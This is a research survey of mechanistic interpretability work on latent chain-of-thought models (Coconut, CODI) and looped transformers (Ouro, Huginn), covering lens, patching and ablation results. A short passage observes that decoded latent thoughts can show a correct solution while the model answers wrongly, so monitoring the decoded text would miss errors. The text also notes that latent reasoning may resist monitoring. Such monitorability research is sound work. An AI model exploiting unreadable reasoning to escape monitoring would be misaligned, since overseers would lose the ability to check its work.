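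$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \frac{\gamma}{M} \sum_{\ell=1}^{M} \big|\, h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{\ell}_{\text{student}} \big| .$$

The first two terms measure errors in the text that each role produces. The third compares the teacher's and student's states in all $M$ layers at one token, the colon in "The answer is:", and adjusts only the student's. The training data omits the last written step because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. In CODI, $g$ is a small MLP followed by normalization. GPT-2 small solved 43.7% of a set of grade-school math problems when trained with CODI, compared with 44.1% when trained to write its steps and 19.1% when trained to answer immediately.

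These models are hard to trace. The logit lens usually works best in the last layers, where the state has to line up with the next word. A latent thought comes from the last layer, but the model never chooses a word from it, so the thought doesn't have to line up with one. Coconut's training places no direct constraint on the vector, and CODI's training compares teacher and student only after the last thought. A thought's effects also spread further than those of an ordinary state. Heads at the answer can attend to it, and it is the input for the next thought, so replacing one thought changes all the later ones unless the experimenter holds them fixed.

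### Intermediate values in a small CODI model

The best evidence that latent thoughts can hold readable steps comes from Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* They trained a CODI version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and tested it on three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24.

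The logit lens showed "8" at the third latent thought and "16" at the fifth. Across 1,000 problems built from 20 templates, the two intermediate values had high probability at those positions, even when the model answered incorrectly. The final answer did not appear in the thoughts, which makes sense because the training data left out the last step. Most other tokens from the lens were hard to interpret.

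Cywinski and colleagues then used activation patching, replacing one thought with an average of thoughts from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate value as the original. When they had a different value, accuracy fell, but only for the third and fifth thoughts. This comparison is much more informative than deleting a thought, because both replacements come from real problems and differ mainly in the intermediate value.

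Another test was whether the answer changes to the right new number. If the fifth thought normally stands for 16 and the replacement stands for 20, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer far more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often. This may be because the question still pointed to the original answer and the model can partly work out such problems from the question alone.

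To remove that second source, the researchers averaged the model's activations on the question over 50 versions of it with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values raised it equally, while thoughts with different values didn't raise it at all. The intermediate values therefore seem to account for nearly all of what these thoughts contribute, but most of the model's accuracy also requires the numbers in the question.

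How much the thoughts help is a separate question. Shen and colleagues compared CODI with a model trained only on answers, which had never seen any written reasoning. Cywinski and colleagues instead trained one model that could answer in three ways:

| Test | Direct answer | Latent thoughts | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math problems) | 36.7% | 41.6% | 42.1% |
| MultiArith (math problems) | 67.8% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
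| SVAMP (math problems) | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 67.2% | 66.9% | 64.8% |

The vector thoughts improve arithmetic scores by up to 16 points but don't help with everyday knowledge. Much of the advantage in the original comparison may have come from training on written reasoning.

### Following one value to the answer

Finding a value in a thought doesn't show how it gets to the answer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, traced that route in a three-layer CODI model trained on a task with a strict order:

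$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

For the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate value is $7 \times 3 + 1 = 22$. The answer is $22 \times 4 + 1 = 89$, which leaves 39 after subtracting 50. The model can't produce the answer without representing 22 in some form, unless it has memorized this combination of inputs.

With three inputs, the intermediate value $s_2$ was readable at all six latent thoughts. The last input, $x_3$, was not readable at any of them but appeared at the token just before the answer, where several heads attended directly to it. The model seems to combine $s_2$ and $x_3$ only at the end.

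Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to the latent thoughts and to the markers on either side of them. Accuracy fell to 3.8%, not much above the 2% expected from guessing evenly among 50 numbers. Because they blocked the markers too, this drop alone doesn't show that the thoughts matter. When they then unblocked one position at a time, any one of the first four thoughts restored most of the accuracy, while neither marker did.

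Patching gave a more precise location. The researchers changed $x_2$ in the question, which made $s_2$ wrong, and then restored the correct run's state at one position. Restoring the state at the opening marker after the second layer corrected every answer. Restoring it at the first thought corrected about 80% of answers, and at the second about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring it at later thoughts corrected none, although $s_2$ was still readable there. When they changed $x_3$ instead, restoring the thoughts had no effect, but restoring the position before the answer corrected every answer.

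These results are consistent with the model working out $s_2$ at the opening marker and passing it into the first few thoughts, where the answer position reads it. The third and fourth thoughts restored most of the accuracy when they were the only source left open, but patching them restored none. This is probably because the earlier thoughts still held the wrong value in the patching test, and the answer position read those too. So a late thought can hold a usable copy of a value without determining the answer in a normal run.

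The model didn't extend this method to longer problems. With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable, even on problems with 31 steps. The arithmetic partly explains this. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 can only give 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so ten different earlier values lead to each result. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 map more than one earlier value to the same result. The chance that none of the last three inputs is of this kind is $(20/49)^3$, or about 7%, so a model can often answer without using the early inputs.

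When the modulus was a prime number such as 41, no input merged values, so the whole history mattered. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the intermediate values were no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same difference when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary functions that either merged states or kept them distinct. Longer problems therefore don't necessarily make a latent reasoning model work through more steps. It may use a shorter method if the task allows one and fail otherwise.

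### The same patterns without the feedback

Hao and colleagues had proposed a more ambitious account of latent thoughts, based on logic puzzles called ProsQA. Each puzzle lists facts of the form "every A is a B" and asks which of two categories something belongs to, so solving it means finding a path through a graph. After each latent thought, the researchers made the model continue in words and recorded the probability of each next category. At first the probability was spread over several categories, and later it concentrated on those leading to the right answer. They interpreted this as a breadth-first search, in which one vector holds several paths at once.

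Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether the pattern depends on feeding the vectors back. They trained a control with the same staged curriculum as Coconut but put fixed, learned tokens where the thoughts would go. The control never passes a vector from its last layer back to its first, but it showed the same pattern. They also trained a Coconut model that kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the stages. In GPT-2, this reversed the pattern, so the right candidates lost probability with each thought. The pattern therefore seems to come from the curriculum rather than the feedback. The reversal didn't recur in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, although the control still matched Coconut there.

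They also found readable arithmetic in the controls. In GPT-2, the logit lens matched a correct intermediate value more often in the control without feedback than in CODI, even though CODI solved far more problems. A model trained only on written reasoning also alternated between intermediate values and formatting tokens, a pattern that earlier work had taken as a sign of a scratchpad in CODI. In Llama, CODI itself did not show this pattern.

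This considerably weakens the lens evidence, but not the patching results from Cywinski and colleagues, who showed that changing the value in a thought changes the answer in a predictable direction. Changing a readable but unused value would not have that effect. The controls do make it unclear whether a model needs feedback to store such values, because a fixed token can also hold a computed value once attention has brought information to its position.

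Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts. These are their results for GPT-2 small:

| Model | Logic puzzles | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut hardly needs its latent thoughts for the logic puzzles, the task that inspired the search account. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, also found this by ending the thoughts early. On two sets of logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with six. When one model learned to answer either directly or through latent thoughts, its direct answers were as accurate as Coconut's and within 0.4 points of CODI's.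 The model might still search while it reads the question, but it doesn't need the latent thoughts to do so.

On arithmetic, Coconut fell from 35.7% to 7.7% without its thoughts, but it is unclear how much of the drop comes from losing intermediate results. Removing the thoughts also gives the model a format that it didn't see in the last stage of training. The model with mixed stages did better without thoughts, possibly because it went back to writing out its steps, which it had recently practiced. Its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model that always writes them. In Llama, the control without feedback fell from 26.8% to 3.9%, a larger proportional drop than Coconut's fall from 33.2% to 12.1%, although the control's thought tokens are identical for every question.

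This objection applies less to patching, which doesn't change the format. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a question with a different answer, then restored the original states at selected positions. On the logic puzzles, restoring the thoughts had no effect. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together was the most effective patch for both Coconut and CODI in GPT-2. In Llama, it worked well for CODI but made almost no difference for Coconut. So Coconut and CODI may lead to different mechanisms even when the task and starting model are the same.

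### Locating influence without naming it

If a thought affects the answer, one can ask which part of the vector is responsible. Aswal and colleagues answer this with gradients. For question $i$ and thought $t$, let $h_{i,t}$ be the vector and $g_{i,t}$ the gradient of the model's error with respect to it. Stacking the gradients for many questions gives a matrix, and a singular value decomposition finds the few directions along which most of them lie. The researchers keep enough directions to cover 95% of the gradients' total squared length and call their span the gradient subspace. If $B_t$ has these directions as its columns, they rescale that part of the thought:

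$$h_{i,t} \;\leftarrow\; h_{i,t} + (\alpha - 1)\, B_t B_t^\top h_{i,t} .$$

For example, suppose thoughts have two entries and the gradients on four questions are (2, 0.1), (−3, 0), (1, −0.1) and (−2, 0). These gradients lie almost entirely along the first entry, so $B_t$ is essentially the direction (1, 0). If the thought is (3, 4), setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the influential part and gives (0, 4), while $\alpha = 2$ doubles it and gives (6, 4).

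On arithmetic, removing this small part of each thought vector lowered accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. The thoughts therefore influence arithmetic answers through this part. Enlarging it changed about as many answers as enlarging random directions did, so that effect was less specific.

On the logic puzzles, removing the subspace did no harm, but enlarging it by a large factor changed more answers than enlarging random directions did, at least in Coconut and the control without feedback. Aswal and colleagues conclude that thoughts influence the answer to varying degrees, rather than being either used or bypassed. I find the puzzle result less convincing than the arithmetic one, because they multiplied the component by as much as 100. As with oversized steering vectors, an effect at that strength doesn't show that the model normally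 uses the subspace.

A gradient subspace also doesn't show what the influential part represents. In the example, the first entry could stand for the number of people on a team, the size of the answer or the model's confidence. The researchers suggest checking whether such directions break down into a few of the Jacobian lens's word directions. Another test would be to copy only that part of a thought from one of Cywinski and colleagues' problems to another. If the answer changed to the number predicted from the new intermediate value, that would indicate that the subspace represents this value.

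### Reasoning steps or a prompt?

Several studies have replaced all of a model's thoughts with those from a different question, and often the answers did not get much worse. If the thoughts held the steps of a solution, the swap should have hurt the answers more.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) swapped latent thoughts between questions in Coconut versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions was 60.9% with latent thoughts from the same question and 61.0% with those from another question. Swapping written reasoning between questions lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. However, the models had learned to use latent thoughts on logic puzzles, and the exam covers general knowledge, so latent thoughts may have been of little use on it.

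That objection doesn't apply to a model called RoT. According to *CALR* (2026), removing or randomizing its latent vectors reduced its accuracy from 43% to 1%. Replacing them with another example's vectors left accuracy at 42%, and replacing them with one constant set left it at 43%. RoT therefore needs suitable vectors in those positions, but they can be the same for every question.

In *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, Lu, Li and Bian (2026) explain a similar result in LatentChem, a chemistry model, by comparing its thoughts to a soft prompt. A soft prompt is a fixed set of vectors that guides a model's responses, much as a written instruction would. They averaged the thoughts for 40 molecules and used that average as the thoughts for all the other molecules. Scores on seven tasks stayed between 96.7% and 101.6% of normal.

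Removing the thoughts lowered the score for describing molecules from 0.156 to 0.061, largely because the model laid out its reply differently. With its thoughts, the model put a description of about 123 words in the scored part of the reply. Without them, it wrote numbered steps first and left only about 17 words for that part, though the total length hardly changed. Telling the model in words to write a descriptive paragraph recovered 57% of the lost score. Without these checks, the drop could easily have been mistaken for a loss of chemical reasoning.

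LatentChem's thoughts also update a separate representation of the molecule, which could carry information about it too. Lu and colleagues tested this by combining the fixed average with the representation from before the updates, and the model still did as well as with its own thoughts. The model also had access to the question throughout, so the thoughts could still contain chemistry, but the results show that any such chemistry doesn't noticeably improve the answers.

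*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) found much the same in a 14-billion-parameter model that plays chess. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, but replacing the model's thought vectors with a single fixed vector made no detectable difference before or after this training. Removing them did a little harm, and setting them to zero left 1% of moves legal before the training and 9% after. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement lies mostly in the model's weights.

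*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures each thought's importance by setting it to zero. In Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion parameters, zeroing a thought changed more answers to arithmetic questions than to commonsense questions, and some steps mattered much more than others. The effects also tended to skip intermediate steps and reach late ones directly, whereas in written reasoning they mostly passed from each step to the next. These patterns may be real, but given the collapse with zeros, part of the effect could come from the zeros themselves.

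Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) take a more favorable view in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, concluding that latent thoughts are compressed reasoning steps that control the answer. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, they found that a linear map could turn these thoughts into close approximations of the states that go with written steps. Small edits to an early thought changed 21.5% or 24.1% of answers, depending on the method. Yet removing every thought changed only 10.7% of answers, and moving a whole sequence of thoughts from one problem to another changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for written reasoning. They designed the small edits to favor a particular answer, so the edits show that the thoughts are a good place to steer the model, which could also be true of a soft prompt.

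The two readings, soft prompt and stored steps, probably apply to different models and tasks. A soft prompt can't explain why, in the CODI model that Cywinski and colleagues studied, thoughts are interchangeable when they have the same intermediate value but not when their values differ. Stored steps can't explain why a constant set of vectors works in RoT. Repeating the same-value and different-value test in the larger models would be useful, since a general swap may miss values that affect only some answers.

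### Finding and checking a whole solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to recover complete solutions from the thoughts. They used only arithmetic problems, where the models do need at least some of their thoughts. In one problem, someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, so the steps give 30, 40 and then 70. The researchers took the ten highest-ranked tokens at each thought and checked whether they included the numbers in a known correct solution, with the inputs to each step appearing before its result.

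When the researchers also allowed numbers from the question as inputs, they found a correct solution in 65 to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly, depending on the model. Solutions from unrelated problems appeared only 2 to 8% of the time, even taking the best of five, so the lists of ten tokens were not long enough to match just any solution. In three of the four models, the thoughts mostly held results and not the numbers used to calculate them. Without the question's numbers, the researchers found complete solutions there in only 8 to 17% of correct answers.

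They also found a correct solution in the models' thoughts for 24 to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong, but the thoughts usually represented a wrong solution more strongly. Someone looking for the right steps would have found them and might have wrongly concluded that the model had followed them.

Their second method doesn't require knowing the solution. It takes the highest-ranked number at each thought, looks for a calculation that could produce it, and tests that guess by changing the question. For example, if the top number is 30 and the guess is 3 × 10, changing 10 minutes to 11 in the question should change the top number to 33. The researchers made three such changes for each step, then joined the verified steps into a chain ending in the model's answer.

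For Coconut in GPT-2, they could verify a full chain for this share of the correct answers:

| Changes that must succeed for each step | Correct answers with a verified chain |
|---|---|
| At least one of three | 93% |
| At least two of three | 84% |
| All three | 67% |

The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for incorrect answers, so a missing chain could be a sign that an answer is wrong. The test covered 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each fit into one token, which makes chains easier to find than in ordinary use.

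This verification shows that the number in a thought changes with the question as the proposed step predicts. It doesn't show that the answer depends on that number, because the researchers changed the question and not the thought. In Liang and Pan's model, for example, the late thoughts would probably pass this test even though patching them restored nothing. Applying Cywinski and colleagues' patches to each verified step would test whether the answer depends on the number.

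### The influence of written reasoning

The models may have readable steps largely because they learned from written ones. Liang and Pan tested this by removing parts of CODI's training. When they removed the loss term that matches the student's states to the teacher's, the late intermediate values were still readable. When they also removed the teacher's task of writing out the steps, the values were no longer readable. Training the same weights to write out the steps therefore seems to matter more than directly matching the states.

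Even with such training, models may become less readable as they grow. The share of Coconut's answers with a verified chain was up to 49 percentage points lower in Llama with 1 billion parameters than in GPT-2, while CODI's share changed by at most 8 points. The clearest evidence for stored steps comes from models with 1 billion parameters or fewer, trained on short arithmetic problems. Cywinski et al. and Dilgren and Wiegreffe both warn that models that learn latent reasoning without written examples, for instance through reinforcement learning alone, might be much harder to read.

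Some researchers instead design the intermediate states to be readable. *J-CoT* (2026) passes weights on vocabulary words from one step to the next instead of an unrestricted vector. It matched or beat the other latent methods in its tests. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) compresses written solutions into eight short vectors and trains a model to generate such vectors from the question. A separate decoder can turn them back into text. The final model reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time.

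A model's answer can differ from the one in its decoded thoughts, even when the decoded text is readable. In one of Ouali and colleagues' earlier versions, the decoded text reached the right answer on 53.2% of problems, but the model answered only 47.1% correctly. So on at least 6% of problems, the text showed a right answer and the model gave a wrong one. The decoder, a language model with 3 billion parameters, may have corrected some faulty thoughts, and in other cases the model may have failed to use a correct thought properly. Either way, someone monitoring the model through the decoded text would have seen a correct solution and missed the error.

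## How does tracing work when the same layers run repeatedly?

Coconut and CODI reason by adding vectors to the sequence after the question. A looped transformer instead does its extra computation at each token, by sending the residual stream through the same layers several times before it predicts the next token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey, write the simplest version as

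$$h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r), \qquad r = 0, \ldots, R-1,$$

where $F_\theta$ is the block of shared layers and $R$ is the number of loops. If the block has $L$ layers, the model runs $RL$ layers but stores the weights of only $L$. This saves memory, but the result isn't equivalent to an ordinary model with $RL$ different layers. In one comparison that Le and colleagues cite, a 12-layer block run twice did better on math word problems than an ordinary 24-layer model (34.3 against 29.3) but was worse at predicting text.

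Most of the tracing work concerns two open models, Ouro and Huginn. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, and another group released Huginn the same year.

| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that repeat | All 48, four times | A core of 4, here 16 times |
| Layers that run once | None | 2 before the core, 2 after |
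| Layer runs per token | 192 | 68 |
| Where the prompt enters | Before the first loop | At every pass through the core |
| Where training scores predictions | At the end of every loop | Only at the final output |

### Giving each pass its own node

A looped model runs each layer several times, so "layer 30" refers to several steps in the computation. Unrolling treats each pass through a layer as a separate node. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) number Ouro's nodes as $v = 48k + \ell$, where $k$ is the loop and $\ell$ the layer, both counted from zero. Over four loops, layer 30 becomes nodes 30, 78, 126 and 174. The unrolled graph runs only forward, so researchers can use patching and gradients as they would in a 192-layer transformer. They can also ablate node 78 alone, whereas changing the weights of layer 30 would affect all four nodes.

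Standard software can trace repeated layers incorrectly without showing an error message. Wang and Reid warn that an ordinary activation recorder keeps only the activations from a layer's last pass. In Huginn, one way of specifying the number of passes turns off gradients throughout the core, which makes every state there seem to have no effect. Huginn also starts its core from random noise, so two runs on the same prompt differ unless the experimenter fixes the random seed.

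Tracing would be much easier if a component did the same job in every pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) found some evidence of this in eight looped models. It used eight statistics to describe where each attention head in the looped block's last layer attends. From pass to pass, a head's statistics changed by at most 0.44 times the typical difference between two heads. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) also found that each loop tends to repeat the stages that an ordinary model goes through once.

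A head with a stable role can still fetch different information in each loop. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, lightly trained Ouro-2.6B to answer who holds a letter after a given number of handovers. They then trained a linear map that adjusts the state before loops 2, 3 and 4. The map raised the number of eight-handover questions answered correctly from 0 to 251 out of 256. They also ran the model without the map, but replaced the fourth-loop attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the adjusted run. This alone gave 248 correct answers, while patterns from the wrong loop gave none. A circuit that merged the four loops into one node per head would not show these differences between loops.

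Comparing passes can also mislead. If a quantity goes from 0 to 7 to 10 and then stays at 10, the last few passes look identical, but they don't show how the model got to 10. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, prove that once a state stops changing, attribution graphs for the later passes must agree and don't constrain what happened earlier. This matters for Huginn, where Olszowiec and colleagues found that the state settles for nearly every token.

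### "Italy" at Ouro's loop boundary

Wang and Reid applied the Jacobian lens, which averages the effect of small changes in a state over many prompts, to both looped models. They used Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers, as a baseline. One of their prompts was "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which doesn't name Italy. At the middle layers, the lens produced words such as "boots" and "footwear" in Ouro's first loop and "Italy" in the second. "Italy" remained readable in loops 3 and 4.

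It would be natural to assume that loop 2 hands "Italy" on to loop 3. To test this, Wang and Reid used the average Jacobian to carry the state from one node to another and checked whether "Italy" was still recoverable:

| Route | Layers crossed | Similarity to the actual later state | "Italy" recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle to near the end | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
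| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

Wang and Reid attribute the failure to Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of each loop to predict the next token. Each loop therefore converts its results into a form close to output words, and the next loop encodes them again nonlinearly. Distance alone doesn't explain the failure, since the Qwen route is about as long and reproduces the overall state less well.

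The information needed to recover the concept must survive the boundary, even though they describe the concept itself as destroyed there. Ouro receives the prompt only once, so information from the prompt can reach loop 3 only through the states at the end of loop 2. Those states might contain "Italy" in another form, or loop 3 might compute it again from "boot" and "country".

The result is also an average over 1,000 prompts, in which effects with opposite signs cancel. Activation patching and single-prompt gradients can still trace effects across the boundary, but a fixed linear map, which would let a researcher reuse one trace on many prompts, can't follow the concept across it.

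### Editing one loop or all of them

Wang and Reid then swapped one concept for another partway through a question and counted how often the answer changed to match. They ran 192 trials, 48 in each of four categories. Ouro's answers to questions about numbers never changed, and the other categories gave these counts:

| Loops edited | Countries | Months | Animals | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
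| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 38% |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 21% |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 25% |

Editing only loop 3 succeeded in 29% of trials, compared with 42% for the same kind of edit in Qwen. Wang and Reid conclude that an edit to Ouro has to cover every remaining loop. When an edit to loop 2 failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 at the end of that loop and then fell to rank 44, while the original answer returned to rank 1. No later loop could undo an edit to loop 4, but those edits failed because the original answer was already too strong by then.

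For countries, though, editing one loop worked almost as well as editing three. The need to edit every loop showed up in the tests with months and animals, so it may not apply to a concept like "Italy".

The effect of an ablation also depends on how much of the state it removes. Deleting a single concept's direction in loop 2 changed none of Ouro's 42 originally correct answers. Deleting ten directions in that loop left only 6 of the 42 correct, while deleting ten random directions in all three loops left 37 correct. An ablation in one loop can therefore have no effect because later loops repair the damage, much as backup heads do in GPT-2.

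### Huginn's two-pass window

Huginn has no trained readout between passes, and the same content stays readable much longer. Wang and Reid found "Tokyo" from the second or third pass onward on the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". But each lens worked only for states within about two passes of the one it was built to predict, so they needed a series of lenses to detect "Tokyo" throughout.

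Huginn evidently keeps recomputing "Tokyo" from the prompt rather than computing it once and storing it. Wang and Reid tested this by changing the core's access to the prompt's encoding, which it normally receives at every pass. When they cut off the encoding halfway through, the median rank of the answer went from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then to about 40,000, no better than chance. When they replaced the encoding with one from a different prompt, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when they replaced it for only the last few passes.

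A circuit for Huginn therefore needs an edge from the prompt's encoding into every pass. Someone who traced "Tokyo" forward from pass 3 might find that it has almost no effect on the output, although "Tokyo" is still readable at pass 15, because the later copy comes mostly from the prompt. Edits fit this pattern. Swapping concepts within reach of the last lens changed 25 of 192 answers, and adding the two earlier windows gave the same 25. Editing only the second-to-last window changed 5. (All these figures are low partly because Huginn answered only 28 of 64 such questions correctly without any edit.)

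### Swapping a concept and inserting one

In some other tests, Wang and Reid asked Huginn to name a concept. When they replaced a concept that Huginn had already computed and was about to name, the new one appeared among its top five answers in 124 of 126 trials (98%). When they inserted a concept that Huginn was not computing and asked what it was thinking of, none of 97 concepts reached the top 100 at any insertion strength, though the insertions improved the median rank from 40,666 to 16,258.

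A failed insertion doesn't show that a direction is meaningless to the model, because the same kind of direction can control the answer when the model is already using a related concept. Researchers can better learn what a state represents by changing it in a task that depends on it than by adding it to an unrelated prompt.

However, the two tests also changed the state at different tokens. The swap changed it at every token, including the one where the model answers, and a lens direction is built to favor its own word. The insertion changed it only at the tokens of the user's instruction, so attention heads had to carry the concept to the answer. This difference may explain part of the gap between 98% and zero.

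The inserted concept was Ouro's top answer 31% of the time, but never Qwen's or Huginn's. At the highest strength, "lightning" reached rank 8 in Ouro, 189 in Qwen and 3,151 in Huginn. Wang and Reid suggest that the results differed because Ouro was trained to predict words after every loop. That is plausible, but the three models also differ in size, design and training data.

### Does Huginn reason in steps?

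In an earlier study, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found little readable reasoning in Huginn. They selected 67 short arithmetic problems that the model answered correctly without writing out any steps. A model that works in steps should represent 6 before 7 when it computes 2 × 3 + 1, but they found no such order. The intermediate and final answers both rose in the rankings during the first few passes, with the final answer ahead, although the two changed places around the sixth pass in most examples.

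Lu and colleagues' readings also depended heavily on the tool they used. When they applied the logit lens to the output of the fourth layer in Huginn's core, they got words such as "friendships" and "impulse". When they ran the same state through Huginn's two final layers before decoding it, they got digits. They acknowledged that their methods might have missed reasoning in a less obvious form.

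Wang and Reid's results show that some of Huginn's content is more readable than this suggests, provided each lens covers only a short distance. But they don't show that Huginn reasons in steps, because "Tokyo" is the final answer to the sushi question, and the intermediate step would be "Japan". In a separate test on two-step questions, swapping the middle concept changed the answer in only 5 of 90 trials. When asked what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Huginn wrongly output "euro", and Italy hardly appeared in its states. The newer study also didn't repeat the arithmetic test, so Lu and colleagues' main finding still stands.

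### Passing only word coefficients between cycles

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by making the model pass on something readable. *J-CoT* does this with an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. It adds eight extra positions after the prompt, called carriers, and repeatedly runs them through the middle of the network:

1. At layer 28, it describes each carrier's state as a combination of Jacobian-lens word directions.
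2. It keeps only the coefficients, meaning how much of each word the state contains.
3. It rebuilds a vector from the same coefficients with layer 12's word directions, and adds this to the carrier's original state there.
4. It runs layers 13 to 28 again.

The cycle repeats until the coefficients almost stop changing, up to eight times in the main tests. The model then generates its answer while attending to the carriers.

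To find the coefficients $a$ for a state $h$, J-CoT minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - D_{28}\,a \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert a \rVert_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\lVert a \rVert^2, \qquad a \ge 0,$$

where the columns of $D_{28}$ are the word directions at layer 28. The $\lambda_1$ term pushes small coefficients to zero, and the $\lambda_2$ term keeps the solution stable when directions overlap.

For example, suppose there are only two words and a state has three entries. At layer 28, "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and "eight" is (0, 1, 0). At layer 12, "spider" is (0, 0, 1) and "eight" is (1, 0, 0). Ignoring the penalties, a layer-28 state of (2, 1, 4) has coefficients of 2 for "spider" and 1 for "eight", so it enters layer 12 as (1, 0, 2). The 4 is lost because neither word uses the third entry at layer 28.

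This restriction had no measurable cost in accuracy. These are average scores on eight tests of math, science and coding:

| Method | What it passes between steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Words | 45.8 |
| Coconut | Unrestricted vectors | 45.0 |
| CODI | Unrestricted vectors | 46.5 |
| Coconut with supervised steps | Unrestricted vectors | 47.5 |
| J-CoT, no extra training | Word coefficients | 47.9 |
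| J-CoT, trained carriers and input strength | Word coefficients | 50.2 |

The experimenters let written reasoning use about as much computation as J-CoT, so the table doesn't show how J-CoT compares with a model that can write at length.

The coefficients also account for only part of the performance. On a different set of four tests, J-CoT scored 53.9 normally and 49.5 without access to its previous coefficients. Every cycle receives the carriers' original states again, and these already contain information from the prompt. As in Huginn, the model can therefore reach an answer without using what the previous cycle passed on.

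Within a cycle, the states in layers 13 to 28 aren't limited to word directions. The coefficients therefore label only the start and end of those 16 layers, and the steps between them still have to be traced. The labels may also be misleading, because J-CoT doesn't require a coefficient for "spider" to represent a spider. Its experiments measure accuracy, not what individual coefficients mean. One could test this by replacing "spider" with "ant" between cycles and checking whether "eight" becomes "six".
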